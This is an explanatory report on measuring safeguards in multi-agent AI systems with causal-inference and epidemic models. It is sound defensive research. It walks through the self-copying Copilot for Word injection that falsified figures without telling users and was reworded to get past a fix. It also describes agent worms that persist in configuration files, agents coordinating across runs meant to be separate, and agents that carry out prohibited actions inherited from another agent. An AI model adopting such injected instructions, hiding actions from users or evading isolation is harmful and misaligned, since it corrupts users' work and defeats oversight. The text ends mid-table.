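# Evaluating safeguards in multi-agent systems where failures spread between agents

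## How does a failure pass from one AI agent to another?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) set up to act through tools over several steps. It takes an action, such as searching a folder, editing a file or sending a message, then reads the result and continues. Each agent has its own context, the text the model is working from at that moment, and some also have a memory that lasts between sessions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as any set of two or more agents that can change what the others do or know. Two copies of one model running side by side with separate contexts count as two agents.

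A failure can pass between agents that don't communicate directly. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected their agents, except in coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a task. But agents working for different employees still interacted through the documents, calendars and codebases the employees shared.

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from agents, such as a filter on what an agent reads or writes, a warning in its instructions, a limit on its permissions, or a rule that quarantines it after odd behaviour. Many safeguards target prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. An attacker can type such text directly into a chat or plant it in a web page, an email or a shared document that the system retrieves later. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware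 Kill Chain* calls the second route indirect prompt injection. This route matters most for spread because anything one agent writes may become material that another agent reads.

### One chain, step by step

On 28 July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed an instruction that copies itself from document to document through Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing. A Copilot drafting session is a modest sort of agent, but the case has every step that a more elaborate chain would have. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, illustrates it with a financial report:

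1. An employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has tampered with. The file contains instructions that a human reader does not see. Copilot strips the formatting before it passes the text to the model, so the model receives hidden and visible text alike. The employee need not even attach the file: according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Copilot can find it unaided while searching the employee's cloud storage for relevant material.
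2. The employee asks Copilot to draft the report, and the model treats the hidden text as part of the request. The agent is now a compromised agent, one that has adopted an injected instruction or an unsafe plan. An evaluator has to fix the criterion for "adopted" in advance, since an agent may read an instruction and ignore it, or carry out half of it.
3. Copilot changes the figures and writes the hidden instructions into the new report. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes two parts to the instruction, one for the damage and one for the copying. In the demonstration Copilot carried out both and mentioned neither to the user.
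4. A colleague uses the finished report as a source for another one. A fresh Copilot session, with its own context, reads the hidden text and the cycle starts again. The attacker's original file can be long gone by then.
5. The harm accumulates along the way. Måløy's demonstration halved every financial figure in a quarterly report, and each further report made from a carrier can come out wrong too, in the hands of people who never saw the market analysis.

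In such a chain, the seed is the first compromised agent or poisoned item, here the market analysis. The outbreak is the set of all compromises that descend from the seed. If one download causes twenty reports to go wrong, those twenty compromises count as one outbreak.

Press accounts differ on how far the Word document worm spreads without human help. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, writes that the attack can spread on its own. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* is more precise, explaining that each hop to a new document requires another drafting or editing step in which Copilot takes in the poisoned file. A person normally starts that step, so the rate of spread depends on how often colleagues reuse each other's documents. The proof of concept shows that the attack can spread this way, but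 it cannot establish how often a hop succeeds in ordinary office use.

Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack. The first fix, a reworked editing feature, went live on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy confirmed that it blocked his original wording, but the same day he got past it with a reworded instruction that set a different task. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later Måløy reproduced the whole chain on the even newer GPT-5.6, and it still worked on the day he published. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Microsoft says it has "addressed the findings" and relies on several layers of protection. Måløy's tests, run with all the current mitigations in place, contradict the claim that the findings were addressed, at least as of late July.

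He attributes the difficulty to the design. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." This argument applies to safeguards that use a language model as the detector. It applies less to limits on permissions, which work however the model interprets the text. The April episode is more useful for evaluating safeguards, because it shows that a test against one fixed wording measures protection against only that wording. In that case, the protection failed when the wording changed.

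### Earlier demonstrations, and what has followed

Researchers had built chains like this before in research set-ups. In 2024, the Morris II study spread self-copying prompts among AI email assistants. Agent Smith, from the same year, spread a doctored image from agent to agent in simulated pairwise chats. Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, spread prompts through direct messages between language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, noted that hidden white text is an old trick, but that Måløy's was the first case he had seen in which such text was designed to copy itself.

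Later work describes attacks that persist across sessions. *AgentWorm* (2026) presents one in which a message leads an agent to rewrite its own configuration file. The surrounding software loads that file at the start of every session, so the compromise outlasts the original conversation, and the agent then attaches the malicious instruction to messages it sends to its peers. Where the model has to rephrase the instruction each time, the copies vary, so a filter that looks for an exact string misses them. The copies also lose meaning with each rephrasing, which limits how far the attack spreads.

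Injection attempts have also been found outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that documented 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. Sixty of them were duplicate posts by a single actor. The count does not show how many agents complied. Evidence on how serious natural spread is today remains thin. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that the Mind Viruses study found the risks easy to mitigate for now.

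### The channels

Messages are the most visible channel through which failures pass between agents. Each message has a sender, a recipient and a time, so an investigator can often reconstruct which agent exposed another to the failure.

Failures are harder to follow when they spread through shared files, because an agent may open a file long after it was written. The failure in the Word case spread entirely through files, as did one in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When another agent, Claude Sonnet, was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly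 told them that there was nothing to find.

Persistent memory carries a compromise from one session of an agent to the next. Before the Word case, Måløy had shown that a malicious web page could get Copilot's summary function to save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has observed numerous similar attempts in real use, in which links with pre-filled prompts try to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memory. Memory can also spread a compromise between agents when several of them read the same store, or when the affected agent writes something that others use.

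A failure can pass between agents through tool outputs, the results an agent gets back from a search engine, a database or another program. Agents tend to treat these results as plain data. An attacker who alters a popular tool can make it return a hidden instruction with the correct answer, and an agent that summarises the answer for another agent may pass on the instruction too.

Finally, failures can pass through shared infrastructure between agents that never interact. Agents from two unrelated companies may use the same public tool registry, reputation score or training dataset, and a fault in that shared resource reaches both.

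On all these channels, an agent is exposed when it reads. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems built on language models, although conventional security focuses more on who may write. An agent with permission to read everything and change almost nothing can still adopt an instruction it reads and repeat it in its next answer.

### Three histories that leave the same log

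Suppose a log shows two agents sending the same confidential file to the same outside address, ten minutes apart. The failure may not have spread from one agent to the other. This could have happened in at least three ways, which have different consequences for anyone measuring a safeguard.

A failure can pass from one agent to another by transmission, in which the second agent reads and adopts an instruction in the first agent's output. In that case, a safeguard that stopped the first agent would also have kept the second from failing.

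Two agents can also fail from a common cause without either influencing the other. They may have read the same poisoned page, or they may run on models with the same weakness. In that case, protecting one would not have protected the other. Anderson distinguishes this spread out of a shared environment from spread between agents. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of contact, because language models go wrong in similar ways. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Wide deployment makes such coincidences even more likely. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, so a single weakness could surface in many unconnected offices on the same day.

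The remaining possibility is an ordinary error passed down a workflow. A planning agent picks the wrong address, the next agent accepts the plan, and both act on it. There is no attacker and no instruction to copy anything. Reid and colleagues call these cascading reliability failures. They cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the upstream errors. Such an error usually spreads only along the workflow, whereas an injected instruction can turn each recipient into a new source. The AI Village file shows that this distinction is not strict, since a plain fabrication stayed in a shared folder and kept drawing agents in.

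Reid and colleagues group several of these under "propagation and contagion", together with false consensus among agents and leaks of one user's data to another. The category works as a list of things to guard against but is too coarse for measurement. False consensus, for instance, can arise because agents yield to one another, which is influence, or because they share a base model and would have made the same mistake without any contact.

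Records of origin help to tell the cases apart. Taint tracing, a technique that Reid and colleagues borrow from computer security, tags each piece of data with its source and carries the tag through every later step. Måløy suggests something similar for generated documents. In a test environment, evaluators can check more directly by cutting the link between the two agents, repeating the test many times, and seeing whether the second agent still fails. Each repetition should be a complete run of the test system from a fresh start, with clean folders and empty memories. A fresh start can be hard to guarantee. Anderson describes safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate. Even proof that agents were in contact may not show that the contact caused a failure. In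 the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared a hidden message board, but Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

### Why comparing agents stops working

The natural way to evaluate a safeguard is to give it to some agents, withhold it from others and compare their incident rates. An incident rate is the number of recorded harmful events divided by a stated amount of exposure, such as agents, runs or hours. A safeguard's coverage is the share of agents in a group that have it.

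Suppose drafting assistant A works from outside documents and drafting assistant B works from A's reports. Without safeguards, a poisoned document leads both to write reports with false figures, causing two incidents. Now suppose A has a filter that strips hidden instructions from everything it writes and B has no safeguard, so coverage is one half. A's report is still wrong, because the filter removes the copied instruction but not the false figures. B's report is right. The filter has cut the incidents from two to one, but comparing the two agents makes it look harmful, because the agent with the filter has one incident and the agent without it has none.

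Some of this comes from A's exposed position, and an evaluator could even that out over many such pairs by randomly choosing which agent gets the filter. Randomizing would not fix the rest, because B's result should show what happens to an agent when there is no filter, and B's report is clean only because A had one. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that the outcome of one unit (here an agent) depends on the treatment (here the safeguard) given to other units.

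Interference can also make a good safeguard look weak. Suppose the filter screens what an agent reads, protecting both that agent and those downstream. As more agents use the filter, fewer are compromised and pass failures on, so agents without it have fewer incidents too. The gap in incidents between agents with and without the filter can then narrow while total harm falls, and an evaluator who looks only at the gap will underestimate the filter's effect.

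## What does it mean for a safeguard to work when agents affect one another?

To say that a safeguard works is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Statisticians call the result an agent would have under a given treatment a potential outcome. If the safeguard is a filter, each agent has one potential outcome with the filter and one without, and the difference between them is the filter's effect on that agent. An evaluator can observe only one of the two. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, call estimating the missing one the fundamental challenge of causal inference.

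When agents don't affect one another, each agent needs only two potential outcomes, one with the safeguard and one without it. Under interference, as with drafting assistants A and B, an agent's outcome depends on which agents in the group have the safeguard. A group of ten agents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments of the safeguard, and each agent has a potential outcome for each assignment.

Nobody can estimate 1,024 outcomes per agent, so Hudgens and Halloran (2008) use averages in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*. For a safeguard, this means fixing the coverage, say at half the group, and averaging an agent's outcome over all the random draws that could decide which half gets it. The average treats a filter on the agent that reads web pages like a filter on the agent that formats the final report. If operators deliberately protect the most exposed agents, the results can differ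 from those of a random draw at the same coverage.

The averages also assume that influence stops at the edge of the group, which epidemiologists call partial interference. A cluster is a group that roughly satisfies this assumption because its agents can affect one another but have little or no contact with agents elsewhere. In software, it is easy to misjudge where the edge is. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, started two copies of a public coding agent's test environment in separate containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. With the default network settings, they could read data in one container from the other. They supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that a path existed but not whether agents would find it. Still, an evaluator who had counted those containers as two clusters would have wrongly assumed they were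 isolated.

### Four effects

In 1916 the physician Ronald Ross introduced the term "dependent happenings" for events whose frequency depends on how many individuals they have already affected. Infections are the standard example, and injected instructions that copy themselves have the same structure. In 1991 Halloran and Struchiner worked out which comparisons make sense for such events. Hudgens and Halloran later formally defined these comparisons for experiments that randomise groups first and then individuals within them.

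Write Y(1, c) for the average share of agents with the safeguard that end up compromised when coverage is c, and Y(0, c) for the same share among agents without it. When no agent has the safeguard, the share is Y(0, 0). Measured from that starting point, the effects are:

- **Direct effect:** Y(0, c) − Y(1, c). This compares agents without and with the safeguard in the same group, at the same coverage.
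- **Indirect effect:** Y(0, 0) − Y(0, c). This is what agents without the safeguard gain because others have it.
- **Total effect:** Y(0, 0) − Y(1, c). This is what an agent gains from having the safeguard and also working among others that have it.
- **Overall effect:** Y(0, 0) − [c × Y(1, c) + (1 − c) × Y(0, c)]. This is the change for the average agent in the group, with or without the safeguard.

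A positive number means fewer compromises. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which follows from adding and subtracting Y(0, c):

Y(0, 0) − Y(1, c) = [Y(0, 0) − Y(0, c)] + [Y(0, c) − Y(1, c)]

Agents with the safeguard receive the total effect, and agents without it receive the indirect effect. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the share c of agents that have the safeguard: c × total + (1 − c) × indirect.

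Suppose 800 of 1,000 agents have a filter. During a test period, 4% of the agents with the filter and 10% of those without it are compromised. In a comparable group of 1,000 agents where none has the filter, 30% are compromised.

| Effect | Calculation (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 − 4 | 6 points |
| Indirect | 30 − 10 | 20 points |
| Total | 30 − 4 | 26 points |
| Overall | 30 − (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10) | 24.8 points |

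Compromises fall from 300 to 52, a drop of 83%. An evaluator who sees only the group with filters gets just 60%, using the usual measure of efficacy, one minus the relative risk (here 1 − 4/10). *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) applies the same formula to the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, where 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group with nearly equal follow-up gave an efficacy of 95%.

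The 60% correctly measures how much a filter reduces one agent's risk when most others in its group already have filters. It understates the filters' overall effect because it takes 10% as the risk without them, when that risk was 30%. Filters on other agents had already cut the comparison agents' risk by two thirds. Relative risks multiply, so 4/10 between neighbours times 10/30 between groups gives 4/30. The corresponding efficacies of 60% and 67% combine to 87%, so they can't simply be added, although the reductions in percentage points can.

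A filter's direct effect means little unless coverage, the share of agents that have the filter, is also stated. Halloran writes the rate of new infections as the product of the number of contacts, the chance of transmission per contact and the share of contacts who are infectious. The share who are infectious falls as the filter becomes common. Suppose the filter always cuts its carrier's risk of infection by 60%. For the first agent to get it, the risk falls from 30% to 12%, a direct effect of 18 percentage points. At 80% coverage, the direct effect of the same filter is 6 points.

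This also means that the direct share of the 26-point total depends on which filters are counted first. If the neighbours' filters come first, they account for 20 points and the agent's own filter adds 6. If the agent's own filter comes first, it accounts for 18 points, and rising coverage adds 8 by lowering the agent's risk from 12% to 4%. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) gives both decompositions. Either is fine as long as the evaluator states which one was used.

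### What the safeguard changes

The four effects measure results and are silent about the mechanism. Three mechanisms are worth separating, because they call for different tests.

A safeguard can lower an agent's susceptibility, meaning the chance that it adopts an instruction after exposure. A filter that strips hidden instructions from incoming email does this. To measure the effect, the evaluator has to expose the agent to such instructions. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent inherits another agent's unfinished work, with a prohibited action already proposed, and receives the message "Continue". Across their four main model set-ups, agents carried out the prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks after exposure. They ran each scenario once per condition in each set-up, so 5% is a single scenario and the low figures are poor estimates of how often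 rare failures occur. The gap is still large enough to show that a test on normal tasks alone would barely distinguish an excellent safeguard from a useless one, since there would be almost nothing to prevent.

A safeguard can also reduce spread from an agent that is already compromised. For example, a rule might hold back an agent's messages to its peers until a separate program has checked them. Such a rule may not protect the agent that carries it. In a modified version of the example, 10% of agents are compromised at 80% coverage, whether or not they carry the rule, compared with 30% when no agent carries it. The direct effect is zero, while the indirect, total and overall effects are all 20 percentage points. Comparing agents with and without the rule within the group would therefore show no efficacy, even though the rule prevented two thirds of the compromises.

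Vaccine researchers detect an effect on onward spread by grouping contacts according to whether the infectious person was vaccinated, and Halloran calls the result efficacy for infectiousness. For agents, the evaluator would group exposures by whether the sending agent had the safeguard, which requires a record of which agent exposed which. Many safeguards will make an agent both less likely to pick up a failure and less likely to pass it on. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* makes the same point about vaccines, whose recipients are less likely to catch an infection and may also be less infectious if they do.

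Results over time roughly indicate whether a safeguard keeps an attack out or stops its growth. *INFA-Guard* (2026) compares several defences for groups of agents over three rounds of interaction. In one set of tests, with poisoned reference material and GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% in round one to 24.3% in round three under AgentSafe, and from 17.3% to 18.0% under G-Safeguard. AgentSafe looks better at keeping the attack out and G-Safeguard at stopping its growth, so a test that ended after one round would have favoured the defence that seems worse at limiting spread. This evidence is weak, because the rate can also rise when the original poisoned material acts again.

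Finally, a safeguard can shorten the time to detection and recovery. A monitor that suspends an agent after an unusual file transfer may not make the agent less likely to adopt a malicious instruction, but if it cuts the time the agent stays compromised from two days to ten minutes, the agent has less time to expose others and do damage. Counting how many agents were ever compromised would miss much of this benefit, so the evaluator should also record how long agents stayed compromised.

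Suspending an agent is only part of recovery. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, point out that stopping further spread does not remove copies already in memories and files, or revoke credentials and permissions already passed on. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. Recovery has to be measured directly because a low rate of harm can have other causes. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the harmless outcomes included refusals, failed attempts and timeouts, so they could not be counted as successful recoveries.

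### When protecting some agents endangers others

The indirect effect can also be negative, most simply through displacement. Suppose attackers compromise 30% of a group in which no agent has a filter. The operator then puts filters on half the agents. The attackers can tell which agents have filters and concentrate on the rest, so they now compromise 5% of agents with filters and 55% of those without. The direct effect is 50 points, and comparing the two halves of the group gives an efficacy of 91%. The indirect effect is −25 points and the total effect is +25 points. The overall effect is zero, because the filters have only moved compromises from the agents that have them to the agents that don't.

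Displacement is an old problem in policy evaluation. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) gives the example of an urban renewal programme that draws capital away from neighbouring towns, which leaves its overall effect unclear. With agents, displacement depends on an attacker who can observe the defences and easily redirect effort. It should matter less for an instruction that copies itself through shared documents without anyone steering it.

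A filter can also hurt other agents by delaying a warning. Without a filter, an agent that reads a poisoned page might behave oddly enough for its operator to notice and have the page blocked for everyone. If a filter silently discards the hidden text, the agent carries on as usual, nobody hears about the page, and agents without the filter keep reading it. An easy way to address this harm is to have the filter report what it removes, but a test that measures only the agent using the filter wouldn't show why reporting is needed.

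Protection may also delay infections until they do more harm. Jia and colleagues cite evidence from Greece that low rubella vaccination coverage among children increased infections in people aged 15 and over, and so increased the number of babies born with congenital rubella. In their own simulations, a vaccine's protection fades to nothing between day 100 and day 300, and vaccinating 90% of a population can then lead to more infections and deaths than vaccinating 70%. This can happen, for example, when transmission picks up late, because many people in the less vaccinated population have already recovered and become immune, so the more vaccinated population has more people left to infect.

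Whether this carries over to agents depends on whether a compromise leads to lasting protection. In the model used by Wu and colleagues, recovery brings no lasting immunity and a reset session is as susceptible as before, so the biological mechanism is absent. A similar effect could still arise if early incidents lead operators to fix the underlying weakness, because well-filtered groups would have fewer incidents to learn from. A filter tuned to one wording would correspond to the fading vaccine, given how quickly Måløy got past Microsoft's April fix. This is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested on agents.

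People's behaviour can eat into a safeguard's benefit as well. Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2026), in *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour*, give an invented example in which vaccination raises the share of people with many social contacts from 30% to 70%. The vaccine would cut disease by 42.5% if behaviour stayed the same, but with the extra contacts it cuts disease by 32.5%. An operator who trusts a filter might likewise let the agent read more outside material, or stop checking its output. A laboratory test with fixed permissions is closer to the 42.5% and a deployment to the 32.5%. (The "direct" in their title has a different meaning from the one above. It excludes changes in the vaccinated person's own behaviour, whereas the direct effect among agents holds coverage fixed and lets such changes count.)

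Multiplying a safeguard's direct effect by its coverage can overstate its overall effect when indirect effects are negative. An evaluator with data from only one group might present this product as a cautious minimum for the overall effect, as several studies of deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines did. In the filter example, the product is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points, well below the true overall effect of 24.8. In the displacement example, it is 25 points, but the true effect is zero. Jia and colleagues show that the product is a valid minimum when indirect effects are not negative. In *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* (2025), they extend the result to programmes that vaccinate people at different times. An evaluator who has measured only the direct effect can't check whether indirect effects are negative.

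### Which effect each decision needs

The developer of a safeguard mostly needs measurements of how far it lowers adoption per exposure, how far it lowers onward spread from agents already compromised, and how quickly it leads to detection. These measurements of the mechanism should carry over to new settings better than an incident rate, which also depends on how many neighbours were compromised at the time. A developer who advertises a direct effect should also report the coverage at which it was measured.

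An operator choosing for a single agent can't change whether other agents have the safeguard. For this operator, the relevant number is the direct effect at the coverage the agent will encounter, which in the filter example is 6 points at 80% coverage. The total effect of 26 points would be misleading, because the agent gets 20 of those points whether or not the operator buys the filter. The total effect is the right number for a company deciding whether to join a scheme whose members would together raise coverage from zero to 80%. The indirect effect matters to anyone responsible for agents that cannot use the safeguard.

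A regulator needs the overall effect, and so does a company that runs the whole group. Coverage is rarely zero when a rule comes up for discussion, so the comparison should start from where things stand. Suppose half the agents already have the filter, and that at this coverage 8% of agents with it and 20% of those without it are compromised. A rule would raise coverage to 80%, where the rates are 4% and 10% as before. Jia and colleagues divide the population for such a comparison by what changes for each part:

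- The 50% that had the filter all along go from 8% to 4%, a gain of 4 points.
- The 30% that newly receive it go from 20% to 4%, a gain of 16 points.
- The 20% that never receive it go from 20% to 10%, a gain of 10 points.

Weighting each gain by its share gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.8 points. A regulator who quoted the 24.8 points measured from zero would credit the rule with gains that voluntary adoption had already produced.

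The operator's and the regulator's numbers can diverge in a predictable way. Suppose a filter costs enough that operators buy it only if it gives their own agent at least 10 points of protection. At 50% coverage it gives 12, so operators buy it. At 80% it gives 6, so they stop, and voluntary coverage settles somewhere in between. Each operator has decided sensibly, but every further filter would also have protected other people's agents, and an operator choosing for one agent has no reason to count that benefit.

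### What to count

All the calculations above use the share of agents compromised, which is convenient, but people often care more about the resulting harm. Vaccine trials face the same choice of what to measure. Halloran notes that they often count disease, while a vaccine may act on infection, on the progression from infection to disease, or on both. For agents, adopting the instruction corresponds to infection, and the harm that follows corresponds to disease. A limit on permissions can prevent nearly all the harm without reducing adoption, because the compromised agent can't send the money or delete the files, but it would look useless if we counted only compromised agents. Wu and colleagues measure harm separately from adoption, using a protected record of the actions the agent carried out, regardless of what it wrote about its intentions.

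Counting compromises can also make a safeguard look better than it is. One compromised agent with access to payments may do more damage than fifty that only draft text, so a filter that works only on the fifty can prevent most compromises but little of the damage. The harm from each compromise can also depend on when it happens. When Jia and colleagues made infections ten times as deadly late in the simulated epidemic, multiplying the direct effect by coverage still gave a reliable lower bound on infections averted, but no longer on deaths averted.

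An evaluation has to state its denominator, whatever event it counts. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, agents or runs in which an attack achieves its aim. Of the 44 evaluation studies that Yang and colleagues audited, 13 calculated one, and the unit and the definition of success varied between them. Suppose a system of ten agents is run 100 times, and exactly one agent is compromised in 60 of the runs and none is compromised in the other 40. The attack success rate is 60% per run and 6% per agent. Neither figure shows whether a defence stopped the attack where it entered the system or several agents later.

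A safeguard must also let agents do their ordinary work, since an agent that refuses every request is very hard to compromise but completes no tasks. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting task completion separately from security results, which seems right, because a combined score hides how much of one was given up for the other. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that a defence can substantially reduce task completion. One defence it tests has a quarantined model summarise whatever the tools return, so that the main model never reads the raw text. That defence had the lowest attack success rate in one comparison, 0%, although none of the defences measurably reduced attacks in which agents colluded. But the summaries left out information the main model needed, and the rate at which agents resolved sets of software problems fell by 9.2 percentage points.

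The size of such a loss relative to the benefit depends on whether an evaluator uses the direct or the overall effect. In the group with 800 filters, if each filter causes its agent to complete nine fewer tasks out of every hundred attempted, and every agent attempts a hundred tasks in the period, the group loses 7,200 completed tasks. That is about 29 tasks for each of the 248 compromises averted overall. An evaluator who counts only the direct effect credits the filters with averting 48 compromises (6 percentage points across 800 agents), or 150 tasks lost for each.

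Interference between agents also affects how much useful work they complete. A summary that leaves out too much can spoil the next agent's work, and a rule that holds back messages slows the agents that would receive them. Laboratory tests have begun to measure this trade-off between safeguards and collaboration. Unchecked failures also waste effort, as when AI Village agents spent four days looking for a contact list that did not exist. A fair account of a safeguard's effect on useful work therefore needs to measure the work completed by the whole group at each level of coverage, including by agents that never had the safeguard.

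## How does protection at a single contact translate into the size of an outbreak?

The examples so far took the share of compromised agents at each level of coverage as given. Epidemiologists predict such shares from what happens at a single contact, using the reproduction number, R. For AI agents, R is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises, counted while nearly all the others are still clean:

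R = (contacts per compromised agent) × (chance that a contact leads to adoption and retransmission)

A contact occurs when an agent reads something a compromised agent has written. The count includes every contact while the agent stays compromised, so quick detection lowers R even if readers respond as before. The chance of spread at each contact depends on both whether the reader adopts the instruction and whether it then passes it on, because an agent that adopts an instruction but never passes it on may do harm without adding to the spread.

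### The threshold at 1

Suppose each compromised agent reaches 8 others, and each of those has a 20% chance of adopting the instruction and passing it on. Then R = 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. A safeguard that halves the chance to 10% lowers R to 0.8.

Starting from one seed, the first generation contains R agents on average, the next R², then R³. The expected size of the outbreak, counting the seed, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … . When R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R), which for 0.8 is 5 agents. When R is above 1, each generation tends to be larger than the one before, and growth stops only when compromised agents run short of clean ones to reach. (Any single seed may still die out by luck.)

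How far an outbreak gets once it takes off follows from a short argument. Let z be the share of agents that end up compromised. Each of them makes R transmissions on average, scattered at random over the group, so the average agent receives Rz. If transmissions arrive independently, the chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). The agents that receive none are the ones that escape, and they make up a share 1 − z of the group. Setting the two equal gives the final-size equation:

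z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

For R = 1.6, the solution is about 0.64. The equation assumes a large group with few seeds, in which every agent is equally susceptible and equally likely to meet any other. It also assumes that no agent is compromised twice and that the safeguards stay the same throughout.

Now put the same agents and the same safeguard into a deployment where each compromised agent reaches 30 others instead of 8:

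| Contacts per compromised agent | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | R = 1.6, 64% of agents compromised if the outbreak takes off | R = 0.8, about 5 agents per seed |
| 30 | R = 6, 99.7% compromised | R = 3, 94% compromised |

The safeguard halves transmission at every contact in both rows, but in the second deployment an evaluator who compared whole groups would see the outbreak shrink by less than 6 percentage points and might discard the safeguard. That could be a mistake, because the effects of independent safeguards multiply. A second safeguard that halves transmission would reduce R from 3 to 1.5 and the outbreak to 58% of agents, and a third would reduce R to 0.75 and the outbreak to 4 agents per seed. An evaluator who tested each of the three alone against an unprotected group would have rejected them all.

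R also depends on coverage, the share of agents that have a filter. If a share c of agents has a filter that cuts the chance of adoption by a fraction e, and agents mix at random, the new R is R × (1 − c × e). With a filter that halves adoption and a starting R of 1.6, coverage has to exceed 75% to bring R below 1. With a starting R of 6, the same filter leaves R at 3 even if every agent has it.

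Wu and colleagues point out that making spontaneous failures, or seeds, rarer gives outbreaks fewer chances to start but does not change the threshold. Whether preventing seeds or slowing their spread prevents more compromises depends on R. Suppose ten seeds a month arrive in a system with R = 0.8, causing 50 compromises. Halving the seeds reduces this to 25, and halving transmission reduces it to about 17. With R = 0.2, the same ten seeds cause 12.5 compromises, and halving the seeds helps more, reducing the total to about 6, compared with about 11 if transmission is halved.

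### Agents that differ

A single R treats all agents alike, but an agent that reads web pages all day and writes reports for everyone plays a different part from one that formats spreadsheets. Wu and colleagues borrow the epidemiologist's remedy, a matrix of who compromises whom. Take a company with research agents and drafting agents:

| | Per compromised research agent | Per compromised drafting agent |
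|---|---|---|
| Research agents it compromises | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Drafting agents it compromises | 0.4 | 0.3 |

One compromised research agent compromises 1.2 others on average, and one compromised drafting agent compromises 0.8. Whether the outbreak grows depends on the mix of the two among the compromised agents. After a few generations, about 66% are research agents, which gives an average of 0.66 × 1.2 + 0.34 × 0.8 = 1.06. This average is the leading eigenvalue of the matrix, the larger solution of λ² − 1.1λ + 0.04 = 0, where 1.1 is 0.8 + 0.3 and 0.04 is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4. It replaces R and has the same threshold of 1.

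A filter that halves transmission into the research agents halves the top row of the matrix and lowers the eigenvalue to 0.67. One seed among the research agents then leads to an average outbreak of 3.4 agents. The same filter on the drafting agents halves the bottom row instead. This lowers the eigenvalue only to 0.93, and the same seed leads to an average outbreak of 15 agents. A filter that halves transmission from the research agents halves the left column and also gives 0.67. Filtering what research agents read therefore has the same effect on the threshold as filtering what they write, although the average size of the remaining outbreaks can differ.

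### Channels with many readers

A compromised agent makes one contact when it sends a private message, but with no extra effort it can make ten by posting in a channel that ten agents read. If each reader has a 15% chance of adopting the instruction and passing it on, R is 0.15 for a single private message and 1.5 for a single post. With ten readers, any chance above 10% pushes R above the threshold of 1.

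Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, apply this to published rates of successful injection. They conclude that a channel read by ten agents would let one compromised agent start an outbreak, even among agents running the frontier model that best resisted indirect injection in LivePI, one of the tests they draw on. An injection rate counts agents that follow an instruction, and some of those may not pass it on, so the conclusion holds only if passing it on is common. A compromised agent may also post more than once, which would increase the spread.

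Agents that read the same post are also less independent than people in a waiting room. If they run the same model and read the same words, they will tend to all fall for it or all resist it. R stays the same, but outbreaks depend more on chance.

### Measurements in simulated offices and households

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) has the fullest measurements of spread so far. The researchers simulated small groups of people at work and at home, where each person has a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't message one another, so an instruction spreads only when one assistant writes a file and another reads it. They built 36 of these worlds with 3 to 12 assistants each, planted one poisoned file in each world, and ran every world twice with each of four models. The planted instruction is for an assistant to remember the attacker's goal and to send new files through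 the attacker's server, which inserts a clean copy of the instruction. Each successful transmission counts as a hop, including the first, from the planted file to an assistant.

| Model | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Adoption after reading a carrier file | Chance that a chain continues one more hop | Early R (larger worlds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 69% | 0.71 | 1.32 |
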